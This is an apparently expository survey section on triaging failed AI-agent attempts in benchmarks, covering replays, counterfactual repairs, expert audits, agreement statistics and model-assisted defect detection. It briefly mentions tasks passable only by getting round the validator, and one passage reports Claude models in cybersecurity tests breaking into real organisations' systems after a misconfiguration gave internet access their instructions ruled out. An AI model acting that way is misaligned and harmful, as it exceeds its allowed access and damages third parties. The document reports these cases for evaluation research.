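A small coding agent shows the same pattern in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026). It made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks and never solved 83 of them. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more attempts between them at each of those 83. The first eight attempts had solved 35% of all tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the next eight should have solved about 29 of the 83, but they solved seven. The other 76 may be too hard for this agent or may be broken, and the number of failures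 doesn't distinguish between the two.

The failures share causes. An agent that can't drag a slider accurately will fail every task that needs one, however often it tries. ScaleWoB contains 11 tasks that need fine control, such as dragging, setting a date picker or pressing and holding. People completed all 11, so the tasks are evidently possible. Gemini 3 Pro completed five, and the other four agents averaged between about 0.5 and 1.5. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on such tasks and $d$ is 20%, five failures mean only a 30% chance of a defect. Using the agent's overall success rate of, say, 40% would instead give 76%.

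It therefore makes sense to estimate $p$ separately for each kind of task. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that the best agent on ScaleWoB passed 50% of tasks that only required the app to end up in the right state, but 30% of those that also required a structured answer. $p$ also depends on the limits set for each run. On Gym-Anything's longest tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 3% with a limit of 500 steps and $5 per attempt, and 27.5% with 2,000 steps and no cost limit. Setting low limits to save money on trial runs therefore lowers $p$ and makes failures less informative.

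Faults outside both the agent and the task can also cause repeated failures. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work, so the 18 failures provide little more information than one would.

Their study gives the best picture of what lies behind repeated failure, although it concerns Terminal-Bench 3, whose tasks come from contributors' submissions and not from a generation pipeline. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no legitimate pass. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted these using runs of the reference solution, runs that submitted nothing, attempts to cheat, and records of what the agents did:

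| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution worked, and no other check ruled the task out | 78 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The task could be passed only by getting round the validator | 4 |
| The evidence was insufficient | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks therefore had an identifiable problem, but 78, or 62%, looked sound. This differs from Anthropic's experience that a task a frontier model always fails is usually broken. The results probably differ because Terminal-Bench 3 is designed to have tasks that current models can't solve, so $p$ is close to zero on many sound tasks. Agents failed one task 33 times although its reference solution worked. Anthropic's rule is better suited to benchmarks of moderate difficulty.

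The 78 tasks are not certain to be sound either. For 53 of them, the reference solution had only one recorded run. A working reference solution also doesn't show that the instruction tells the agent everything it needs, or that the validator would accept a different solution.

Still, a replay is an obvious next step after a series of unaided failures, since it takes only one run and can show directly that the task is possible. Another option is to give the agent a hint. *CLI-Universe* selects tasks that are solvable but not too easy by keeping a task only if an agent fails without an internal hint and succeeds with it. The same pair of runs could help with diagnosis, since a success with the hint suggests that the agent lacked an idea and that the app itself works. It would not show whether the instruction should have contained the hint.

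### How many failures reach the experts

In ScaleWoB, every failure by the validation agent goes to a human expert. The best agent that Liu, Ye and colleagues tested, ByteDance's seed-1.8, passed 42.5% of the 120 released tasks. An equally good validation agent would fail about

$$120 \times (1 - 0.425) = 69$$

of them. These are tasks that people had already checked by hand, so nearly all of the 69 would be agent errors. For a pool of 1,000 tasks of similar difficulty, the experts would receive about 575 trajectories.

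Defects add to this number. If 12 of the 120 tasks are defective and the agent passes 42.5% of the other 108, about 74 tasks fail, and the experts read roughly six trajectories for each defect they find. If the agent gets a second, independent attempt at every failed task, about 48 failures remain. In practice more would remain, because the agent tends to fail the same tasks again.

The experts' queue would also contain a disproportionate share of long trajectories, which are the most laborious to review, because success rates on ScaleWoB were much lower for long tasks than for simple ones. Long tasks take about 25 steps on average, and simple ones take about 15.

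The most direct remedy is to use a stronger agent. Seed-1.8 dates from December 2025, and newer models would probably do better. An agent with an 80% success rate would fail only 24 of 120 sound tasks. People passed 92% of ScaleWoB's tasks, so human testers would leave about 10 failures to explain, but they would have to attempt all 120 tasks by hand.

The choice of agent can change the apparent quality of a set of tasks. *X-Coder* (2026) ran four models on generated programming problems and treated very low scores by the strongest, GPT-5-High, as a sign that a problem might be flawed. GPT-5-High's solutions passed fewer than 20% of the tests on 3.1% of the problems, compared with 13.1% for DeepSeek's R1-0528. A builder relying on the weaker model would have had about four times as many problems to investigate, most of them probably sound.

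Builders can also avoid the queue by discarding every task that the validation agent fails, as Gandhi and colleagues did, but this biases the benchmark towards tasks the agent can already do.

### Using several different agents

Running several agents helps most when they fail for different reasons. If one agent can't drag sliders and another can, a pass by the second clears the task. With agents whose success rates are $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k$, the term $(1-p)^k$ in the formula becomes

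$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

This still assumes independence, which is more reasonable for different models than for repeated runs of one model, though the difference is smaller than one might hope.

In WebForge, Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models, and two of them again without screenshots, on the 934 tasks that had passed the replay. The best of these 14 configurations, Gemini 3 Pro with screenshots, failed about 225 tasks, while all 14 failed on only 107. Reviewing only the tasks that all 14 failed, instead of every task the best one failed, would therefore roughly halve the number to review, but it would require 13 more runs per task.

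Agents that use different models can also share a weakness in the program that controls the browser. WebForge's first version of the wedding site displayed form errors in browser alert boxes. Many of these programs can't dismiss alert boxes, so every model running in one would get stuck at the same point. The repair agent replaced the boxes with ordinary text on the page. Builders need to vary the program as well as the model to get attempts that are closer to independent.

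When one success is enough to accept a task, running more agents also raises the chance that a lenient validator will accept bad work. A task that one agent passes and 13 fail is probably hard, but the passing trajectory is worth reading.

Easy tasks that every agent fails are the most suspicious. Of WebForge's 107 unsolved tasks, 69 are at the hardest level and 23 at the middle one, which fits Yuan and colleagues' view that unsolved tasks mark the limit of what the models can do. The other 15 are at the easiest level, where on average fewer than four of the 14 configurations failed a task. If the configurations had failed independently at their average rates for that level, the chance of even one unsolved task among the level's 301 would be less than one in a million.

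Those 15 tasks must therefore share something that the average easy task lacks. All of them passed the replay, so an agent that knew the answer could complete them. The remaining possible causes are an instruction that leaves something out, an expected answer that only the planner would consider correct, an obstacle like the date field, or a difficulty that the planner underestimated. A person would have to read the trajectories to find out which.

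## Expert triage of failed attempts

Liu, Ye and colleagues have human experts triage ScaleWoB's failed trajectories, but they do not publish the protocol, the rate of agreement between reviewers, or a count of how many failures were caused by the agent and how many by the environment. Studies of other benchmarks, most of them hand-built, provide much of the missing detail.

### What the reviewer needs

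A trajectory alone leaves too much open. In the mouse shop with no working cart, for example, it shows that the cart was empty but not why. To find out, a reviewer needs:

- the instruction exactly as the agent received it, with any limits on steps or time
- the trajectory, with the screen before and after each action
- the stored data at the start and the end, and ideally after each step
- the validator's code and its result
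- the app's source code.

The stored data show that the cart was still empty right after the agent clicked "Add to cart", so the agent was not at fault. The validator's code and the source code together show a second fault: the validator requires an order status that no button can set. A reviewer without access to this code might fix only the cart and send back a task that is still broken.

Generated apps are convenient here because the builders have all the code. ScaleWoB's apps also keep their data in the browser's local storage, so saving a copy of it after every step should add little overhead.

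### Finding the first wrong step

A failure often becomes visible long after its cause. In the 1,140 failed trajectories of *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the decisive error came a median of 48 recorded steps before the end, and in 28% of the trajectories it came more than 100 steps before the end.

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 204 failed attempts at tasks from OSWorld, the hand-built desktop benchmark. Annotators confirm the final failure, then trace back to the earliest step that introduces a new error, skipping steps that only inherit an earlier one. They record that step, a category, the evidence, the correct action, and a confidence level. The evidence must be concrete and come from the trajectory, such as a mismatch between what the agent intended and what the next screen shows. One of the five categories covers faults in the environment, tools or benchmark,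 such as an unexpected system dialog.

Before discussion, two annotators chose the same category in 94.6% of cases and the same step in 85.8%. This agreement is high for such long records, but the annotators were checking diagnoses that a model had proposed, which may have made their answers more similar.

The first error in a failed attempt may come from the app. In that case, it is the first screen or stored value that differs from what the agent's action should have produced. The agent's later actions then tend to look worse than they are. For example, an agent that tries to add the same mouse to the cart four times looks confused, but it is responding sensibly to a button that doesn't work.

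"First wrong step" also has several definitions. *AgentRx* (2026) defines it as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if replacing it turns the failure into a success. Suppose an agent sets a wrong date filter at step 5 and skips a final check at step 20 that would have exposed the mistake. Only step 5 meets the first definition, but both steps meet the second. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object to scoring diagnoses against human labels because a different but equally valid repair point counts as wrong.

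Most annotators identify the cause of a failure by reading the transcript. Those for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) named the earliest step that caused the failure, but were not required to test whether a different action there would have prevented it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. For example, aimless scrolling before a failure could have caused it or could be the agent's response to a dead button. Running the task again is a better option when a reviewer can reset the software.

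### Repeating the task by hand

The easiest test is for the reviewer to reset the app and try the task. If the reviewer gets stuck at the same point as the agent, the app probably has a defect. If the reviewer finishes, the task is possible, at least for a person using the app by hand.

It is safer for reviewers to send the same commands an agent would send, and to count them. ScaleWoB's agents act through a fixed set of commands, such as click, swipe, long press and type, and have at most 100 steps. Dragging a slider with a mouse doesn't test whether a swipe command between two points moves it.

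The reviewer can also replay the agent's recorded actions. If the result differs the second time, timing or chance played a part. Matching replays are weaker evidence that neither did, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with a hand-built benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved snapshots of 24 states, restored each one five times, and ran the same fixed sequence of decisions from every copy. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

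The snapshots had left out only the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original. Without it, a reviewer could replay a failure twice, get the same result both times, and still be looking at something that never happened to the agent. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only pass or fail would have missed the problem.

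ScaleWoB's published reset function doesn't set the clock or fix any random numbers. If an agent tapped a carousel just as the slide changed, the reviewer may never reproduce the failure. Failing to reproduce a fault is therefore only weak evidence that the app is sound.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once there is a suspect, the reviewer can change it, leave everything else alone, and see whether the attempt now succeeds.

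To test whether the environment caused the failure, the reviewer repairs the suspected fault and keeps the agent's actions. If the fault is in the validator, the corrected validator can check the stored end state without a new run. If the fault is in the app, the reviewer can reuse the recorded actions only up to the fault, because the later ones were responses to it. The agent then has to choose new actions from that point.

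To test the agent, the reviewer leaves the environment alone and replaces one action. Canale and Soulis do this in a simulated back office for an online shop. They restore the state before a chosen step, carry out a replacement action there instead of the agent's own, and let the same agent continue. They do this $k = 5$ times, then make five more runs in which the agent's original action goes in at the same point. If $s_{\text{new}}$ runs succeed with the replacement and $s_{\text{old}}$ with the original action, the effect of the replacement is

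$$\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{k} - \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{k}$$

The second term is a placebo. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try by chance, and without the placebo the reviewer would credit those successes to the new action. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old one, the effect is 60 percentage points. With only five runs on each side, though, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in ten even if the change made no difference. The same control is useful when the reviewer changes the environment and lets the agent continue.

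The two experiments together give four possible results:

| | A better action leads to success | No better action leads to success |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairing the environment leads to success** | Either change is enough, so the experiments don't settle who is at fault | Probably an environment defect |
| **Repairing the environment doesn't help** | Probably an agent error | Several causes, or the wrong suspect |

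It is risky to blame failures in the bottom right cell on an environment defect that nobody has found yet, because an agent can fail again even with expert advice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restarted 144 failed attempts one step before the error that human annotators had identified. The agent succeeded in 20 of them with no diagnosis, and in 46 (32%) with the human diagnosis and suggested correction. In many of the other 98, the agent probably just made another mistake. In Canale and Soulis's tests, for five of the 62 failures, no single action proposed by any of 13 models led to success, although a solver program can complete every task their generator produces.

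The top row can mislead too, because a change to the environment can help an agent without repairing anything. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) took tasks from five hand-built environments and checked that all of them were solvable within the limits on turns and text. It then made the environments more helpful, for example by having a product search also return the items sorted by price. Success rates rose by 6.7–12.5% on average, depending on the environment. The original search wasn't broken, and the agent could have sorted the prices itself. A repair meant as a test should therefore restore only what the instruction and the interface already led the agent to expect.

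### Would a competent agent have passed?

When either change is enough, the reviewer has to decide whether a competent agent would have passed with the same instruction and interface. This is easy for a dead checkout button or a wrong tap, but harder when the instruction is vague or the right control is out of sight. ScaleWoB's "Client Sync" task has both problems.

The agent searched the mail for an event that was in the calendar, found nothing, and scrolled until it failed. Searching the mail first was reasonable in a mail app, so the first wrong step was scrolling after the search failed. The task is possible, because a person could open the side menu, find the calendar and read off the answer. Adding "in the calendar" to the instruction would very likely have made the attempt succeed, and so would replacing one of the scrolls with a tap on the side menu, though Liu, Ye and colleagues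 don't report trying either change. The case therefore belongs in the top left cell.

They count the failure against the agent, as weak exploration. One argument for this is that the instruction is vague about where to look but clear about what to find, so an agent whose search comes up empty has reason to look elsewhere and can recognise the right event when it finds it. People asking for help with their phones don't usually name the screen either, and Liu, Ye and colleagues meant to include ambiguous tasks.

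On the other hand, the agent works from screenshots, and a closed side menu gives little sign that a calendar exists. The task is sound if it is meant to test exploration as well as reading event details. If it is meant to test only reading, an agent that can read the details can still fail, which is a problem of task validity. The published verdict seems right, but only because of what the builders wanted to measure, and a reviewer should record that reason. It would be better evidence if a person who had never seen the app had solved the task from the instruction alone, but the paper doesn't give human results for each task.

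ScaleWoB's 11 fine-control tasks are much easier to judge because their wording isn't in dispute and people completed all of them. Two small doubts remain. Some of the controls respond only to a long press, which the screen may not indicate, and the people may not have used the agents' swipe commands. A reviewer could settle the second doubt by sending those commands by hand.

Song and colleagues describe a harder case of hidden information. In a medical records system, the tool that fetches a patient's records returns only some of them by default, and agents often carried on as if they had them all. If neither the reply nor the tool's description shows that records are missing, a competent agent has no reason to ask for more, and the interface is at fault. If the description mentions the limit, the agent should have checked. A sentence of documentation can therefore determine whether the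 same failed trajectory counts as an agent error or an environment defect, which is a good reason to give reviewers exactly what the agent saw.

Human success is the most practical evidence that a competent agent could complete a task, but people make mistakes too. On ScaleWoB, people passed 97% of simple tasks and 89% of long ones. They passed nine of the 11 tasks that involve calculation in each of two rounds. The builders had checked these tasks by hand, so the failures may be arithmetic mistakes, but a wrong expected total would produce the same result. If a person fails a task, someone should check it again before calling it defective.

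### An audit of 660 mismatched columns

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed published triage. ELT-Bench is a hand-built data engineering benchmark in which the agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse, and writes SQL queries that turn the raw data into specified tables. The validator compares every column of those tables with the expected column.

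An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data correctly in 96 of the 100 tasks but passed the second stage in nine. Of the other 87, six ended too early to produce the required tables. The remaining 81 had 660 mismatched columns in total.

Zanoli and colleagues used an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to audit each of the 81 tasks. They gave this auditor the instruction, the source data, the expected tables, and the first agent's queries and results. For each mismatched column, the auditor compared the values and guessed what had gone wrong. It then wrote a query to test that guess, ran it on the source data, and compared the result with the expected column. It repeated this until every row matched or it ran out of plausible interpretations. It found an exact match for 630 columns and reported its closest attempt for the other 30.

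A data engineer then read every report, checked the diagnosis, the query and the match figures, and assigned each column to one of 14 categories. In broader groups, the results were:

| At fault | Cause | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Flawed logic in the query | 221 |
| Agent | Wrong way of joining tables | 157 |
| Agent | Wrong source, missing domain knowledge and other errors | 64 |
| Benchmark | Validator rejected an equivalent answer | 156 |
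| Benchmark | Column description was ambiguous | 32 |
| Benchmark | No reasonable query gives the expected values | 30 |

The benchmark was at fault for 218 mismatched columns, or 33.0%, but 67 of the 81 tasks, or 82.7%, had at least one such column. The share of tasks is higher because a failed task had about eight mismatched columns on average. If a random third of all mismatches were the benchmark's fault, a task with eight mismatches would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

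The larger figure includes tasks in which the agent also made errors. Only 12 tasks had benchmark errors alone, while 14 had only agent errors and 55 had both. When Zanoli and colleagues fixed the validator and removed the 30 bad columns, the share of tables that the same agent got right rose from 22.7% to 32.5%, so most of the failures remained.

### When both are at fault

The failures on those 55 tasks can't be attributed to the agent or the environment alone. The agent wrote at least one wrong query in each, so it would have failed even on a perfect benchmark. But some of these tasks were also impossible. The 30 columns with unobtainable values are spread over 24 tasks, and nobody could have completed those in full. If every failure on an impossible task counts as false, even when the agent also made errors, then between 24 and 36 of the 81 failures (30–44%) were false, depending on how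 many of the 24 tasks are among the 12 that had only benchmark errors. That range is well above the 15% of failures that had only benchmark errors and well below the 82.7% that had at least one.

Recording each cause of a failed attempt separately is more useful than giving the whole attempt one label, because the list of repairs depends on the causes. ELT-Bench makes this fairly easy by checking each column. ScaleWoB's validators return one verdict per task, so a reviewer who finds a clear agent error early in the trajectory may stop there and miss a later environment defect, such as a broken checkout. Before classifying the failure as an agent error, the reviewer should at least confirm that the rest of the task works.

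One cause of failure can also hide another. When Song and colleagues made it clear to agents that more medical records were available, failures to find the data fell from ten to none in a set of 30 tasks. But four attempts then failed because the extra records used up the text limit. A reviewer who tests one repair at a time could discard a correct diagnosis because the task still fails.

Choosing one label can have consequences beyond a benchmark score. In cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet although their instructions ruled this out, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after rerunning the models with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and shown bias in interpreting signs that the systems were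 real.

### How far reviewers agree

One engineer sorted all 660 columns, so Zanoli and colleagues had three other people sort a random sample of 50. They report the agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance.

Suppose $n$ raters each put $N$ items into categories, and $n_{ij}$ of them put item $i$ into category $j$. The share of pairs of raters who agree on item $i$ is

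$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

With three raters and two categories, this is 1 when all three agree and 1/3 when one dissents. The average over all items is the observed agreement $\bar{P}$. If $p_j$ is the share of all labels that went to category $j$, two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree with probability $\bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2$. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

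$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The three raters' observed agreement on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault was 94.7%, which means they were unanimous on 46 columns and split on four. Kappa was 0.851, which implies chance agreement of about 64%, as would happen if roughly three-quarters of the labels blamed the same side. Observed agreement on the exact category was lower, at 79.3%, but kappa fell only to 0.755 because chance agreement across the 14 categories was only about 16%.

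The raters saw only the auditor's reports and a guide to the categories, so the figures show that people reading the same diagnosis will put it in the same category, but not that they would have reached that diagnosis independently. Zanoli and colleagues ran a test of that kind on the 30 columns without a reasonable match. Three engineers wrote their own queries from the instruction and the source data, without seeing the auditor's work. Any two of them got the same values for 57.8% of the columns on average, and they matched the auditor's proposed corrections for only 36.7%. Those are the worst 30 of the 660 columns, so agreement would surely be higher on the rest, but the gap from 94.7% is large. Because of that gap, Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns instead of correcting them.

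Another check casts some doubt on the share of failures attributed to the agent. Three engineers compared values from 15 of the 474 columns that the audit had classed as agent errors or ambiguous descriptions. By majority, they judged the values in seven of the 15 columns equivalent to the expected answer. If that held for all 474, the benchmark would be at fault far more often than the reported 33%. The sample is tiny, and the paper's account is inconsistent, since it also reports that the validator disagreed with the engineers on all 15, but the check would be worth repeating with more columns.

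### What a matching query proves

The audit relies on queries that reproduce the expected answer. Such a query shows that some rule derives the answer from the source data, but not that the instruction describes that rule or that a competent agent would have chosen it.

One column in ELT-Bench is supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a discussion site. The auditor tried five sensible readings, including the highest reputation, the most posts and the most upvotes, but none gave the expected column. Selecting users with a reputation of exactly 995 reproduced every row. Two users have that score, and they rank around 306th on the site, while the top user has more than 87,000. No reasonable person would write that query from the description, so Zanoli and colleagues rightly attribute the failure to the benchmark.

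A near match is even weaker evidence. Only 56 of the 91,966 posts carry the mark, so a column of all zeros would match 99.9% of the rows. The five sensible readings matched fewer, between 98.1% and 99.7%.

An auditor who can add filters freely can write a query that matches almost any set of expected values, so a match alone doesn't show whether the agent or the environment was at fault. The reviewer also has to look at how the matching query differs from the agent's. In one table of countries, the agent gave Aruba's GNP growth as 0.0441 and the benchmark expected 4.41. Multiplying by 100 made all 178 values match, so the agent's formula was right and the validator was too strict. But if the matching query joins two tables in a way the description clearly calls for, and the agent's query doesn't, the agent was wrong.

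Assigning fault is contentious when the wording is vague. One column asks for matches won in "the 2010 season" of European football, where seasons span two calendar years. The agent used 2009/2010, which matched the expected values for only about 40% of teams, while 2010/2011 matched completely. Zanoli and colleagues blamed the benchmark for an ambiguous description. When an agent took "winnings" in motor racing to mean victories but the benchmark meant points, they blamed the agent for lacking domain knowledge. Another engineer could easily have classified both cases the other way.

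In "Client Sync", an agent that looks in the wrong part of the mail app finds nothing and can try elsewhere, but an agent that picks the wrong season for the football column gets a plausible number and no sign of a problem. It therefore makes sense to be stricter with the agent in "Client Sync". Even so, Zanoli and colleagues kept all 32 ambiguous columns in the corrected benchmark, because they think agents should handle unclear requests. Counting those columns against the agent, as ScaleWoB did with its vague task, would lower the benchmark's share of the fault from 33.0% to 28.2%.

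### Proving that a task is impossible

The auditor's failure to find a reasonable query for 30 columns doesn't prove that none exists. Reviewers can't do much better for most software, but a proof is possible when a task's specification is precise enough.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built a benchmark in which agents write programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Each of its 43 projects has a set of formal specifications, and the agent has to prove that the code satisfies every one. Language models did much of the work of translating the projects from existing software, with a person reviewing each stage. An agent that suspects a defect can submit a proof of that instead, in one of three forms:

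- the reference code violates the specifications
- no possible program satisfies a particular specification $S$, or $\neg\exists\,\text{impl}: S(\text{impl})$
- each specification in a group can be satisfied by itself, but no program satisfies them all.

One project decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses "=" as padding. One specification required the decoder to recognise this padding, while another required it to reject every character in certain ranges, one of which includes "=". No program can do both, so every agent would have failed, and there is no need to ask what a competent one would have done. Manual reviewers had missed the contradiction, although the proof takes one line once the definitions are written out.

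During development, this method exposed 38 defective specifications in nine of the released projects, and Ye and colleagues repaired all of them before scoring any agents. Sixteen came from a single project and some shared a cause, so the 38 are not all separate discoveries. The agents' own proofs were valid for 34, and the researchers had to reconstruct or reproduce the evidence for the other four.

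People still had to judge every case, because a proof that two specifications conflict doesn't show which one to change. In the Base64 project, the curators took "=" out of the rejected range because they knew, from outside the proof, that padding is part of the format. Under a specification in another project, combining two lists of bits always keeps the length of the first. The reference code cuts the result to the length of the shorter list, so any shorter second list is a counterexample. Either the code or the specification could have been wrong, and the curators decided that the specification should cover only lists of equal length.

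The method also misses specifications that are wrong but possible to satisfy, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The column of "influential" users would pass this kind of check because some query produces it.

Generated apps rarely come with formal specifications, but their source code sometimes allows a similar argument. If a validator requires the status "placed" and nothing in the code can write that value, the task is impossible and needs no more trial runs. In their census of generated websites, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instead tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. This is weaker evidence of impossibility, because a longer sequence might still work.

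## Using language models to help with triage

Expert triage is slow, so builders have started using language models for parts of it. In the audit of 660 mismatched columns, for example, a model proposed each diagnosis and an engineer checked it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from hand-built benchmarks, many of them about command-line work or data analysis.

### Three agents and a maintainer

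Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hand-built set of 89 command-line tasks, some months after its release. They reviewed whole tasks instead of single failed attempts, but used past attempts as evidence. The work has four steps:

1. One agent gathers the task's files, records of earlier attempts and problem reports from users, without judging them.
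2. An auditor agent labels the defect, if it finds one, states where it is, and drafts a repair.
3. Another agent runs the reference solution, challenges the auditor's label, looks for missing evidence, and checks that the repair fixes the cause and not just the symptom.
4. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the benchmark, decides what to do.

The auditor chooses its main label from a short list that includes "no defect." A mismatch means that the instruction and the validator disagree. For example, one task's validator required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. Drift means that something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, has changed since the release. An environment issue means that the setup or the memory and time limits can stop a correct solution from running reliably. Buchanan and colleagues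 found that a few labels tied to likely repairs were more useful than free-form opinions, because maintainers could compare reports and had something definite to check.

They added the third step because auditors in pilot runs often missed drift. Drift can be hard to spot because a task's files may look just as they did when the task still worked. Running the reference solution exposes any drift that breaks that solution, as all the drift in this audit did.

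The agents can't change the benchmark themselves. They work on a repair for up to five rounds, and then the maintainer receives a proposed change to read.

### Agreement and accuracy

Two strong auditors, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, agreed on the main label with a kappa of 0.80 over the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues also tested three cheaper models on the simpler question of whether a task should be flagged at all. The closest pair agreed on 79 tasks, with a kappa of 0.77, and the other two pairs each agreed on 69, with a kappa of 0.55. On specific labels, the cheaper models had a kappa of about 0.6 for mismatches and environment issues but only 0.21–0.41 for drift.

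Auditors can agree and still be wrong, so Buchanan and colleagues also compared the workflow's flags with the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired. Precision, the share of flagged tasks that needed repair, was 57.1%. Recall, the share of repaired tasks that the workflow had flagged, was 71.4%. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks, and only one set of counts fits these percentages:

| | Repaired | Not repaired | Total |
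|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| **Not flagged** | 8 | 46 | 54 |

A maintainer who read only the 35 flagged tasks, instead of all 89, would have found 20 of the 28 defective ones and missed eight. This is clearly better than chance, because 35 random flags would have found about 11. But the same counts give a kappa of only about 0.44 between the workflow and the maintainers, well below the 0.80 between the two strong auditors.

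Even these results may overstate the workflow's performance, because the workflow helped to produce the list of repairs. The audit was the first to identify 14 of the 28 tasks, while earlier audits and user reports had covered the other 14. If the 20 correct flags include all 14 of the audit's own discoveries, the workflow found only six of the other 14. A defect that nobody noticed isn't on the list, so it can't count as a miss. Buchanan and colleagues turned off web search during the test so that the auditors couldn't look up the user reports, but this doesn't make the list independent of the workflow.

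They ran a fairer test on 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. The Harbor team reviewed all 34 by hand, flagged or not, and confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags, a precision of 86%. With so few flags, the true precision could be as low as 60%. Precision also tends to rise when more of the tasks are defective, and Harbor's builders had converted many tasks to a common format, which can introduce new defects.

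The manual review also found three defects that the workflow had missed: a wrong reference answer, a validator whose result could change between runs, and an instruction with two plausible answers. The workflow also missed two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 tasks. Some of those tasks already had flags for other defects, so a correct flag doesn't mean that the auditor found everything wrong with a task.

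### Checking a task's files against each other

A model can also audit tasks without any new runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the validator's code and the environment's configuration, and asks it to find contradictions between them. The model handles each task in a single call. It merges findings that one repair would resolve, cites the relevant lines, and gives each finding a confidence score. BenchGuard drops findings that score below 0.3.

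Tu and colleagues used language models to look for defects in ScienceAgentBench, a hand-built set of 102 data analysis tasks that had already passed several rounds of expert review. One instruction told the agent to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the validator searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Each file looks fine by itself, which may be why the reviewers missed these mismatches. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects.

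Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 from the files alone, and four other models found seven each. Tu and colleagues then also gave the models a program that an agent had written for the task, with the validator's result and log. Opus found 11, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 10 each, Gemini 3.0 Flash found eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still found seven. An agent's program probably helps because it shows another possible reading of the instruction. The prompt warns the auditor not to assume that the agent is right.

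BIXBench, a hand-built bioinformatics benchmark, is a better test, because BenchGuard itself had found those 12 defects. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 BIXBench tasks, fixing 24 problems. The best model identified 13 of these exactly, and the five models together identified 20. A model judged which findings matched, and Tu and colleagues checked every exact match by hand. Also giving the models a short summary of what an agent had done, rather than its whole program, had mixed effects. Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 11 problems to 16, Opus fell from 13 to 8, and the total for all five rose from 20 to 21.

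The five models produced 383 findings on BIXBench, of which 272 did not match anything the experts had changed. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about grading, with no harm shown | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification with no effect on scores | 44 |
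| Probable contradiction that affects the answer | 24 |

The last row contains five distinct problems after deduplication. In one, the reference solution silently discards two samples. All five models flagged this, but the experts hadn't changed it. About 65% of the findings gave no reason to expect a wrong score, but they were quick to dismiss. The models' audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. Sorting the findings took under an hour, so most of the cost is the reviewer's time.

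Builders can cut false alarms by testing each finding before a person sees it. In *Veritas* (2026), a model reads the source code of validators and lists possible faults, which the researchers then try to confirm by running examples. They conclude from the model's 723 findings that it tends to rate faults as more serious than they are, but seldom reports one that doesn't exist.

The builders of generated apps have all the code, which should suit BenchGuard's approach. A model reading the code could notice that a validator requires an order status that no button sets. It would have more trouble noticing a label hidden behind a banner, which may be apparent only on the screen. Tu and colleagues have not tested BenchGuard on web or desktop benchmarks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that after a single check by a language model, generated websites still had many defects that blocked tasks.

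### Looking for defects in trajectories

Models can also search trajectories for signs of a defect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested this on hand-built benchmarks and compared the results with human grades. The flaw closest to a broken app was tool failure, such as a missing software package or an unreachable website. GPT-5.4 found 74% of the tool failures that people had confirmed, but its scores imply that only about one in six of its flags was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 17%. These estimates are rough because confirmed failures were rare.

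Many false alarms came from missing context. Commands often fail in this kind of work, and CORE-Bench leaves some packages uninstalled on purpose because setting up the software is part of the task. The trajectory alone doesn't show that these failures are expected, and it doesn't reveal faults in the validator's code, so the model needs the same material as a human reviewer.

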